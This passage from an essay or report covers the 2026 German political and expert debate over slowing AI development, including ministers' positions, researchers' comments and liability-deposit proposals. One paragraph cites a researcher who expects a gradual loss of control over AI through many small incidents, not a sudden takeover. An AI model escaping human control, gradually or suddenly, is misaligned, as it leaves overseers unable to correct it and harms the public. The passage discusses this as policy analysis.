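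Other politicians in the governing parties set different priorities. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary at the digital ministry, complained that Europe was concentrating too much on regulation and falling behind (Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026)). The Christian Democrat Ralph Brinkhaus wanted worldwide standards whether or not development stopped (*Politiker fordern weltweite Standards für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was more receptive to a slower pace than President Trump was (Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026)). Her position matters for Germany because the Commission could restrict models throughout the EU.

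Researchers were divided. The headline of heise online's *Debatte über KI-Pause* (2026) quotes the complaint that every large German kitchen has stricter controls. The Science Media Center, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked nine researchers, including the legal scholars Silja Vöneky and Matthias Kettemann. Its summary in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' proposals as sensible starting points that needed working out and should involve existing regulators, and the risks as real but almost impossible to quantify.

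Vöneky and Kettemann have also written about making companies act more responsibly. With the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt, Vöneky proposed in 2022 that companies should deposit money before they sell a high-risk AI product and get the money back if the product causes no harm. Kettemann, in *Wie kann die KI-Entwicklung sicherer werden*, explains why AI companies themselves could do much to make AI development safer. Both ideas assume that development continues. A deposit would also do little about a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

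Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety group in Stuttgart, agreed with the direction of Amodei's plan but doubted that a coordinated slowdown was compatible with an American race to stay ahead of China. He expects a gradual loss of control through many small incidents and thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely. If he is right, there may never be a week, as there was in 1977 and 2008, when everyone agrees that parliament has to act. He also pointed out that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense, so a government that passed a moratorium to gain time for testing would have trouble finding people to do the tests.

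In Diskursmonitor's *„Künstliche Intelligenz“*, the linguist Friedemann Vogel objects that calls for an "emergency brake" reduce complicated regulation to a simple mechanism and reserve it for exceptional moments. He also reports the suspicion that the companies wanted a pause from expensive competition. A legislator should take that suspicion seriously, since a moratorium could protect the companies that already have the best models. But the technical warnings could be true even if the suspicion is correct.

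The government's priorities had not changed by late autumn. At a conference in Berlin in early November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, 2026). On 19 November digital minister Karsten Wildberger said that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Wildberger*, 2026). A moratorium bill would have no majority under these conditions, even though parliament can legislate quickly. But a government's position can also change quickly, as it did in March 2011, when Angela Merkel abandoned her own coalition's nuclear policy within three days.
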